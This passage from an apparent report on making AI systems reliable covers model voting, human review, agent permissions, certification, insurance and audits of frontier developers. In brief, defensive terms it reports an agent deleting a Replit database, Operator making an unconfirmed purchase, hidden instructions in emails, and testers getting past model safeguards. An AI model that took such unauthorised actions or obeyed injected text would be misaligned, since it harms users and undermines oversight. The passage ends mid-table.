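Where no exact check exists, engineers can ask several models and take the majority answer. In *Why Generative AI Fails*, Gorbunova recommends this and compares it to having backup parts in a machine, but gives no measurements. The benefit depends on how often the models get the same questions wrong.

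Take three models that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to pay an invoice, and suppose that each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong when at least two models are. If their failures are independent, this happens with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. Now suppose that half of each model's failures come from questions that all three get wrong. These make up 5% of all questions. On the remaining 95%, each model must be wrong about 5.3% of the time to bring its total to 10%. The majority's failure rate is then

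0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058

or 5.8%, about twice as high. Adding more models with the same shared failures could never reduce it below 5%.

The contrast is much sharper if the system accepts only unanimous answers and sends the rest to a person. With independent failures, the three models agree on 73% of questions, and only 0.14% of those answers are wrong. With the shared failures, they agree on 86%, and 5.8% of those answers are wrong. Requiring unanimity then gives no better accuracy than the simple majority.

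Knight and Leveson found such shared failures among programs written by different people, and language models have them too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

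Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Buying from several suppliers therefore protects a customer less than it seems to, especially if the customer chooses the best model from each.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. It does not measure how often that happens, so it does not mean that models share 60% of their failures. It still matters for voting, because two models that make the same mistake can outvote a third that is right, instead of visibly disagreeing as they would if their mistakes were different.

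Shared mistakes also make a model a less reliable judge of other models. Kim and colleagues marked models' answers against those of one model instead of the official key. The model used as the judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underestimated stronger models, because it marked them down on questions that it got wrong itself. A company that uses a model to check another's work needs people to mark some of the answers so that it can measure this bias.

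### A million steps without an error

Voting worked extremely well in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models' success rate had collapsed beyond five or six disks.

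The researchers gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. Each prompt contained the overall strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. The model had to give the next move and the resulting positions. The system repeated the prompt until one answer had appeared three more times than any other, then passed the new positions to the next call.

If a single answer is right with probability p, the wrong answers all agree and the votes are independent, then a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

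1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The researchers found error rates of around one in 1,000 for short answers. Without voting, a model with that error rate would have almost no chance of making a million correct moves. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes would raise the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task, so a task ten times as long would cost only slightly more than ten times as much.

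The votes were not fully independent. When the model's reasoning became confused, its answer tended to be long or badly formatted. Error rates rose to about 10% for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format instead of trying to repair them, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

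The puzzle suited this method unusually well. The researchers knew how to divide it into steps and supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. They could measure the error rate beforehand because they knew every correct move. Two votes counted as the same only if they matched exactly, which works for moves but not for paragraphs, because two good paragraphs can be worded differently. Most importantly, the right answer was more likely than any wrong one at every step. If a model instead gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, adding votes makes that answer almost certain to win.

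Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. They wanted to know whether a model could follow instructions for a very long time, and they leave planning to future work. An early version in which models also divided up the task did well at multiplying large numbers. The experiment is convincing evidence that a long job can succeed despite a high error rate per step, but few office tasks have a known strategy and steps whose answers a computer can compare.

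### Handing doubtful cases to people

A system can also decline to answer and pass the request to a person, which engineers call abstention. A system's coverage is the share of requests it answers itself. Reducing coverage can lower the error rate if the system correctly identifies which requests are difficult.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests. The model's confidence in its answers is 99% for 600 requests, 90% for 300 and 50% for 100, and these figures match how often the answers are correct. People review the model's draft answers to the requests it hands over and correct 80% of the mistakes.

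| Requests handed over | Coverage | Errors among automatic answers | Total errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.6% | 86 |
| The 100 least certain | 90% | 4% | 46 |
| The 400 least certain | 60% | 1% | 22 |

Reviewing the first 100 requests removes 40 errors, but reviewing another 300 removes only 24 more, so each further correction takes five times as much work. The company would also be wrong to advertise a 1% error rate based on the last row, because customers would receive 22 wrong answers in 1,000, including those the reviewers miss.

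This works only if the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and Rabanser and colleagues found that some of the newest models had become worse at distinguishing the two on open-ended tasks. If the model's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, handing over 400 requests would leave the error rate among the other 600 at 8.6%. Disagreement between several runs can be another warning sign, but it misses the mistakes that a model makes every time.

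People may catch fewer than the assumed 80% of mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists graded about 82% correctly when the suggestion was right but only about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from about 80% to 20%. The study used images rather than a language model's text, but it directly measured how experts perform when they see a machine's wrong answer first. A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the model's answer may avoid some of this influence, but must do most of the work again.

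People pay less attention to warnings when many of them are harmless, as the Therac-25's operators did. Similarly, a person who approves 200 correct refunds in a row may stop reading the requests.

A company can measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes by adding known mistakes to their queue, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted mistakes, their true catch rate probably lies between two-thirds and nine-tenths. If the planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones, the test will overstate how many real mistakes the reviewer catches.

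### Limiting what an agent can do

Review comes too late if an agent has already acted. Telling an agent not to do something is a weak safeguard because it only makes the action less likely, as the deleted Replit database showed. Access controls can block the action. If the agent's database account has no permission to delete anything, the database will reject a delete command whatever the model writes. Under what programmers call the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access its job requires.

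The same applies to asking for permission. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A payment service that requires a code from the user's phone would require confirmation even if the agent didn't ask for it. Similarly, the Therac-20's independent circuits protected patients when its software went wrong.

Unlike tests and votes, limits of this kind cap the damage even if nobody knows how often the agent fails. Suppose a shop lets an agent pay refunds of up to £50 and handle 1,000 requests a day. The worst possible loss is £50,000 a day. A daily limit of £2,000 on total refunds reduces this by 96%, whether the losses come from a bad update, an unusual customer or an attacker who has hidden instructions in an email.

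The limit also blocks legitimate refunds on a busy day, so someone must be available to raise it. Strict permissions make an agent less useful. An agent that cannot change files cannot repair a program, and if it asks before every change, its user soon starts clicking "yes" out of habit. A sensible compromise is to let the agent take reversible actions freely and require approval for the rest.

Engineers can make many actions reversible. An agent can edit a copy of a program, which a person later merges with the original. It can move files to a holding area that empties after 30 days, or hold emails for ten minutes before sending them. But a payment to a fraudster or a leaked medical record may be impossible to recover. Backups also need protection from the agent. If its account can delete both the database and the backup, one error can destroy both, which is called a common-cause failure.

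Undoing an action only works if someone notices the mistake in time. If an agent slowly enters wrong prices for a month, yesterday's backup will contain most of them.

### Staged release and rollback

A company can release a new version to a small share of users before everyone gets it. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day, and an update causes a serious failure about once in 500 requests. If the company sends 1% of requests to the new version, it has an 86% chance of at least one such failure on the first day. It should expect about two, compared with about 200 in a full release.

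The first day would probably not reveal a rarer fault. If the fault causes one failure in 50,000 requests, the first day's 1,000 requests have a 2% chance of triggering it, but it would cause about two failures a day after the full release. The company can keep the new version at 1% for longer or increase its share in steps. The early users should also resemble the later ones. Employees, who often try new versions first, may know how to word their requests and never make the mistakes customers make.

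If failures rise, the company can roll back to the previous version. It can do this quickly only if it has kept that version running, along with its instructions and settings. The company should also decide beforehand what failure rate will trigger a rollback, because a team that has spent months on an update may be tempted to explain away the first failures.

Rolling back to an earlier version does not reverse the decisions the new version already made about customers. If the new version refused valid claims for three days, someone still has to find the people affected and pay them. The company can do this only if it recorded each request, the version that handled it and the action that followed.

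## Standards, certificates and insurance for AI products, 2023–2026

A customer who buys an AI product usually can't see whether its maker tested it well, restricted its permissions or kept an old version to roll back to. Factory owners and buyers of electric lamps once had the same problem and came to rely on a stamp or an approved list. Since 2023, standards bodies, governments and private companies have created similar schemes for AI, but only some of them involve testing a model's answers.

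| Scheme | What it examines | Who checks | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (US) | Nothing, because it is guidance | Nobody | Never |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (international) | How an organisation manages AI | A certification company | Yearly visits, with renewal every three years |
| AI Act rules for high-risk systems (EU) | A product and its maker's records | Mostly the maker | Before sale and after a substantial change |
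| GB/T 45654-2025 (China) | A service's answers, training data and safeguards | Mostly the provider | Before filing and after important updates |
| AIUC-1 (private) | An agent's behaviour and the safeguards around it | An auditor that the scheme's owner has authorised | Tests at least every three months |
| SOC 2 (US accountants) | A company's internal controls | An accounting firm | Usually every year |

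### Guidance and management systems

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, a company decides who is responsible, works out where its system could do harm, measures those risks and acts on the results. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions. One of the risks is "confabulation", NIST's word for confidently stated false answers.

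This guidance is voluntary, and NIST does not inspect companies, issue certificates or set an acceptable error rate. But under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can defend itself in court by showing that it substantially followed NIST's generative AI profile.

Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. Auditors check whether an organisation has an AI policy, has named the people responsible, assesses the risks of its systems and corrects the problems it finds. The certificate covers how the organisation works, and only in the parts of the business it submitted for audit. The standard doesn't set a minimum level of performance for any model, so a company whose chatbot answers one question in ten wrongly could be certified if it had measured the error rate,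 judged it acceptable and kept the records.

This is evidence about the developer's methods, so Littlewood and Strigini's objection that such evidence doesn't measure the product applies here too. It is also weaker than the evidence in aviation, where DO-178 prescribes particular tests.

The value of a certificate also depends on the certifier. Accreditation bodies check certifiers. In Britain, this is the job of the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which has been developing accreditation for companies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. American accounting firms are also entering the certification business. O'Bannon (2026), in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, reported one firm's accreditation in July.

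### Europe's late standards

The European Union's AI Act sets product requirements only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants, judging creditworthiness and controlling safety functions in machines. A customer service chatbot is normally outside these rules. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act sets no figure for accuracy, but the maker must state the system's level in the instructions.

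Harmonised standards are meant to turn legal requirements into something engineers can check. A company that follows a standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers, so a regulator who disagrees has to show why. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered the maker's quality management.

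The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay because companies had no standards to follow. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

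American states made the boiler code compulsory after engineers had written it, but the EU passed its AI Act before engineers had finished the standards to support it. Even once the standards are ready, most makers of systems on the Act's high-risk list will assess their own products. Some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features need assessment by an outside body, for example if the maker has not applied harmonised standards.

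### China's question banks

China has one of the few official tests for language models with numerical pass marks. The national standard that sets out the test, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, and DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba helped to draft it. According to the translation in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and updates it at least once a month. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and people mark the model's answers. Testers also draw at least 1,000 at random for a second test, in which automatic tools such as keyword filters mark the answers. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

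A model could score 100% by refusing every question, so the standard also describes two refusal tests. In the first, testers ask at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. In the second, they ask at least 300 questions that it should answer, including some about Chinese history, religion and politics, and it may refuse no more than 5%.

A single test of 1,000 questions is large enough to apply the 90% pass mark fairly well. A service that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time has about a 3% chance of passing, while one at 91.5% has about a 96% chance. A service can still pass with 100 unacceptable answers. Providers choose the questions to cover risks, not to match everyday use, so the share of unacceptable answers that ordinary users see may differ from one in ten.

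Safety has a partly political meaning in this standard. Its first group of risks includes inciting people to subvert state power and harming the national image. Only two of the 31 risks concern grossly wrong or useless answers, and those two apply to services with special needs, such as medical or financial information. Providers must take technical measures to improve accuracy, but the standard sets no pass mark for it, so a chatbot that often gave the wrong train times could probably pass.

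Providers can also prepare for the test. For example, the standard suggests improving the model with a bank of risky questions and then testing it again. If a provider used the same questions for its official assessment, the score would overstate how well the model handles new ones.

The pass marks are not strictly mandatory. A catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* lists it as a recommended standard, and the appendix with the refusal tests is for reference. The legal force comes from a separate rule, which requires providers to file a generative AI service with the authorities if it can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The standard supports that filing process. Under the earlier technical document reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, providers carried out the assessment and submitted the report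 when they filed. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

These filings show that a government can make numerical testing a routine part of launching a chatbot, but not how strictly officials check the reports. CSET doubts that China can enforce the more demanding requirements while its AI companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so often.

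On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. 周 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*, quotes Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, promising to review the rules periodically and change those that no longer fit. The agency also plans "sandboxes", in which companies can try out products under supervision, and services to assess and certify products, but it announced no new thresholds for passing. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that the standards would accompany a general AI law, which China still lacks.

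### Testing agents every quarter

AIUC-1 is a private standard for agents, owned by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) in San Francisco. It covers subjects including security, safety and reliability. The auditing firm Schellman (2026) became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February, and in May it certified agents that the software company Fieldguide (2026) sells to accountants. According to Fieldguide, certification involves thousands of scenarios designed to make an agent misbehave, which testers repeat at least once a quarter.

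This comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to testing the product. But even a perfect score would not show how often an agent fails when it faces a new form of attack or handles ordinary customer requests.

Quarterly testing suits products that change often, but it leaves gaps. If a faulty update arrives at a random moment between two tests, the next test will be about 45 days away on average. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day will complete about 45,000 in that time. The developer still has to test each update itself before releasing it.

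In October 2026 AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint review. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as combining AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an examination that many business customers already ask their software suppliers for.

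Certified public accountants carry out SOC examinations, which evaluate a service company's internal controls, according to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*. An accountant might check, for example, that former employees lose access to customer records. SOC 2 was not designed to test whether an agent can be tricked into sending those records to a stranger, and AIUC-1 does not replace an accountant's examination of the whole company. A buyer has reason to want both, though neither guarantees that the agent's answers are correct.

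AIUC writes the standard, authorises the auditors and offers insurance. Offering insurance could make it strict, since an insurer that pays for failures has a reason to find them first, but this incentive depends on how much of the losses AIUC bears. If AIUC earns most of its money from certificates while others pay the claims, it has a reason to keep the test easy. Its auditors also face the problem that Anderson and Fuloria described, because developers can choose the most lenient auditor.

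### Medical devices and aircraft

Regulators of dangerous products have stronger powers, because they can keep a product off the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat patients. The maker must show that the software is safe and effective for that use, whether or not it contains a language model.

A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application to the FDA, which suits a scanner better than a model its maker retrains every few months. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

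Suppose a company sells software that uses a language model to find urgent cases among patients' messages to a clinic. Its plan might let it retrain the model every three months and send each new version straight to clinics, provided that version finds at least 97% of 2,000 urgent test messages and does no worse for patients who write poor English. If the company also wants the software to recommend drugs, it has to apply again because the plan doesn't cover that.

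Such a plan works best when the maker controls the model. A company that rents a model also needs the supplier to promise not to change or withdraw it without notice. The FDA's review covers only the medical product, so a general chatbot is outside it as long as its maker doesn't offer it for medical use, even if doctors ask it about their patients.

Aircraft regulators have more difficulty with language models, because developers of critical software trace each requirement to code under DO-178, and nobody can trace a requirement to particular parameters in a model.

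In 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap that separates AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service. The FAA plans to gain experience with low-risk uses first. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency grades AI by how much authority people keep. A language model that helps a mechanic search a manual would therefore be much easier to approve than one that controls an engine, because the mechanic can read the page before touching the aircraft.

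### The quality of the assessors

Most AI products have no regulator of this kind, so customers depend on private assessors, whose own quality is uncertain. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. Together they added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent assessors made up a fairly small part of that market.

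The UK government's roadmap for third-party AI assurance found that the quality of assurance services is unclear, according to techUK's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology launches Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance* adds that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service did not accredit the existing certificates for AI assurance, so a buyer could hold a certificate from an assessor whose competence had not been independently checked.

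The government considered three remedies, which the accountants' institute ICAEW summarises in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025). The government could certify or register individual assessors, but it thought a regulated profession might be premature while the subject was changing so fast. It could certify particular procedures, such as a test for bias, though a similar scheme for security products had been slow and too expensive for many firms. Or the accreditation service could approve whole companies, but this depends on technical standards that are still few and narrow.

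Assessors also need access to the system. An assessor who sees only a developer's documents can check that a test took place, but not whether the developer chose easy questions. According to the roadmap, assessors may have to see inputs, outputs, the algorithm and records of changes, among other things. The problem is most severe with frontier developers, because they keep their models secret.

For the time being, the government chose to bring the industry together. Computer Weekly reported the launch of a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing. The government also promised £11 million for new assessment methods. According to techUK's *One year on*, the consortium was still working a year after the roadmap on a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need and a guide to the access they should have.

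### Pricing an agent's mistakes

Insurers gave factory owners a reason to repair their boilers, and they could give companies that use AI agents a reason to prevent mistakes. Suppose a shop's agent handles 500,000 refund requests a year and makes a mistake that costs $4,000 in one of every 50,000. The insurer can expect to pay $40,000 a year. If the shop adds an approval step that cuts the rate to one in 200,000, the expected cost falls to $10,000, and the insurer can offer up to $30,000 off the premium.

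*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) identifies "silent" cover as the main concern, meaning old policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. An insurer may have to pay under a consultant's liability policy for an AI agent's bad advice, even though it never asked about agents when it set the price. Careful users then pay the same as careless ones. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

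Trout works for AIUC, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers, so they have a commercial interest in a larger market, but they are candid about the obstacles. The first is that insurers have too few claims to calculate a price. An insurer that has seen ten claims can be 95% confident only that the true average number is between about five and 18. More years of data would narrow the range for boilers, which changed slowly. Trout and colleagues point out that agents improve too quickly for this to work, because last year's claims involved much weaker agents doing different work.

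One proposal is to use test results in place of missing claims data, as cyber insurers do when they hire people to try to break into a customer's network. This is sensible, but a test score predicts claims only if the tests resemble the customer's own tasks. The harm from a failure also depends on where the agent is used. An agent that fails one test in 100 might lead to a few refunds at a travel agency, but to a patient's death at a hospital.

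Losses that hit many customers at once are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year, so it pays $10 million a year on average. If the claims are independent, they will total more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If every claim instead comes from a fault in one model that all the companies use, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but $50 million in reserve, which would be enough to survive the independent claims, would not keep the insurer solvent after the shared fault.

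Trout and colleagues report that three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments. Signing up more customers therefore does little to spread this part of the risk. A single insurer also has less influence than the boiler insurers had, because a shop cannot repair a model it rents the way a boiler's owner could replace a cracked plate. The insurer can make the shop limit refunds or keep backups, but it would need to work with other insurers or the supplier to get the model changed.

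Many insurers have responded with exclusions. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying model supplier for now, because insurers cannot yet cover them. This exclusion protects insurers from a year of billion-dollar losses, but leaves customers to bear the losses from failures they can do least about.

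Some insurance is designed specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's insurers for AI tools that perform worse than expected. This cover might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but not for a single wrong answer. It comes close to insuring reliability, and it gives the insurer a reason to measure accuracy at the start. Recamara (2026), in *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*, reports that the insurer CFC has explicitly included AI in its intellectual property policy, as part of a wider programme.

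Snape (2026) reports in *Does AI need its own insurance market?* that dedicated AI policies were gaining ground in October 2026, but much of the risk still spanned ordinary policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes and company directors. Trout and colleagues think cover worth billions of dollars for a single company is possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. They point to American anaesthetists, who pooled records of malpractice claims and used them to make surgery safer. The procedures in those claims were fairly stable, so insurers would have to share data on AI agents much faster to get the same benefit.

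### Whether certificates predict fewer failures

A certificate would be most useful to an insurer if certified agents led to fewer claims. It is not yet known whether they do, because there has been little time to build up a record. AIUC-1 had no authorised auditor before February 2026, and Europe's high-risk rules do not apply yet.

Older certificates for websites and computer security have a mixed record. In the 2000s the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with sites that didn't. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, apparently because the requirements were weak and dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. Edelman found that a stricter rival seal had some value.

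The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme requires specific protections, such as prompt security updates, and the government reports that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims. Part of this difference may be because careful organisations are more likely to apply. But AI certificates need this kind of evidence, which is based on losses rather than paperwork.

An insurer could separate the effect of certification from the carefulness of the applicants by offering free certification to a random half of its customers and comparing the two groups' claims. If 4% of uncertified customers made a claim each year and certification cut this to 2%, the insurer would need about 1,100 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. It would also have to count claims caused by a shared model fault separately, because one fault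 could affect both groups on the same day.

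## Outside testing and audits of frontier developers, 2023–2026

Certificates and insurance mostly cover products that companies build on a few underlying models. Those models come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI. Until 2023, frontier developers mostly tested their own models or hired outsiders to test them on terms the developers set.

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with independent experts. They did not promise to show the experts any particular material, or to cancel a release if the results were bad. They could also withhold bad results. If a weak safeguard has a 20% chance of passing any one assessor's test, and the results are independent, a developer that hires five assessors has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵)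 of getting at least one favourable report to publish.

### Government testers

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during a summit at Bletchley Park where leading developers agreed to let governments test their next models. The United States announced a similar institute the same week. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

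Developers were slow to give government testers access to their models. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the UK AI Safety Institute anything like pre-release access. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute that August.

The two institutes then examined a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. They tested its knowledge of biology, its ability to write software and break into computers, and the strength of its safeguards. The American testers got past the safeguards in most cases using publicly known tricks. Other companies' models had the same weakness. Neither institute had the power to delay a release.

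By December 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and had found a way around the safeguards of every system it attacked. But some safeguards had clearly improved. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method of getting forbidden biological information from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Developers were also testing safeguards privately, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to government testing.

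### Thirty days before release

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. On 2 June 2026, he signed a new order that set up a voluntary review before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes this as a full circle in 17 months.

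Trump's new AI executive order encourages developers to give the government access to a model 30 days before its public release. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), an earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the administration dropped it after companies complained of overregulation. The final version also bars federal agencies from requiring developers to get a licence or approval.

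Thirty days is enough for some useful tests, such as METR's measurement of a model's time horizon, which usually takes one or two weeks. But if testers find a serious problem in the third week, the developer has little time to fix it, and the testers have even less to check the fix.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the review works. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a set of classified tests, which the National Security Agency would use to decide which models the review covers. The commentator Goryachev (2026) writes that the government had agreed on the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by early August, and that the companies helped set the threshold.

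Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers prepare for the questions. But secrecy also prevents anyone else from checking whether the threshold exempts a model that needs testing. The government could reduce this problem without revealing the tests by publishing how many models it examined, how long it had to examine each one, and how often a developer changed something as a result.

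### What an auditor would see

Testing a model before release shows little about how its developer protects it from theft or how employees use it before the public does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed that outside auditors examine the whole company. Miles Brundage, who led the work, is at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits.

The auditors would check the company's safety claims, then compare its practices with its stated policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would need to examine the models' internal workings and learn how the company trained them. They would also read records of management decisions, check how the company divided its computing power between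 projects, and interview staff.

What an audit finds can depend on who chooses the records. Suppose a company made 1,000 decisions to update a model, 50 of them without a required approval. An auditor who examines 60 of the decisions at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If the company chooses the 60, even a careful auditor may find none.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and examine more of the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

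At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet do an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. For example, auditors would need a reliable way to tell whether a company had given them a different model from the one its customers use. The levels are still useful now because auditors who use them have to state how much they took on trust.

An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse when one of them stops being true. If an auditor approved a model on the assumption that it could not use the internet, that approval would end once the developer gave it access.

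### Lessons from Enron

The proposal borrows from the audit of company accounts. Investors can't go through a company's books, so an accounting firm examines them in confidence and publishes an opinion. The company pays the firm, which gives the firm a reason to be lenient. Laboratories that developers choose and pay to evaluate their software have the same incentive.

Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million in 2000 for the audit and another $27 million for other work. Enron had been hiding its debts, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen collapsed soon afterwards. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. Congress also barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

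Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and new ways of paying for audits.

Financial audits still have serious faults under this system. In 2023 the accounting board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed. The inspectors often select riskier audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower. A poor audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Without the inspections, nobody would know how common the problem was, and AI auditors have no such inspections.

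AI auditors would have a harder job than financial auditors in at least two respects. A financial auditor can ask a company's bank to confirm the company's balance, while nearly all the evidence about an AI model comes from its developer. Financial auditors also apply detailed rules for measuring profits and debts, but no such rules exist for measuring how dangerous a model is.

Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that could gain business from the auditing it proposes, including METR, the insurer AIUC and UL Solutions, which grew out of William Merrill's laboratory for electrical goods. This gives developers reason to question what so much auditing would cost and how many failures it would prevent, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

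### Safety cases

In some dangerous industries, the operator gives its examiner a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The method grew out of the nuclear plant licensing that Britain introduced after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957.

Offshore oil companies had to adopt it after the Piper Alpha disaster. In July 1988 workers on this North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. A government inspector had visited the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found such inspections too superficial to test how well a company managed safety.

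From 1992 each operator had to explain in writing what could go wrong on its platform and why its precautions were good enough, and had to get the regulator to accept the explanation. No British platform has had a disaster of that size since. Operators also installed better shut-off valves during those years, partly because preparing the explanations had made them look for weaknesses, so it is hard to separate the effect of the valves from the effect of the requirement.

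A safety case has three main parts. The claim is a statement of what is safe and under what conditions. The evidence consists of tests, calculations and records. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, and it usually divides the claim into smaller ones that are easier to check.

Suppose a developer claims that a beginner cannot use its model to break into a bank's computers, because such an attack needs skills that beginners lack and the model can't supply.

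| Smaller claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks cover the skills an attacker needs | Security experts matched each step of past attacks to a task | An attacker may find a new route |
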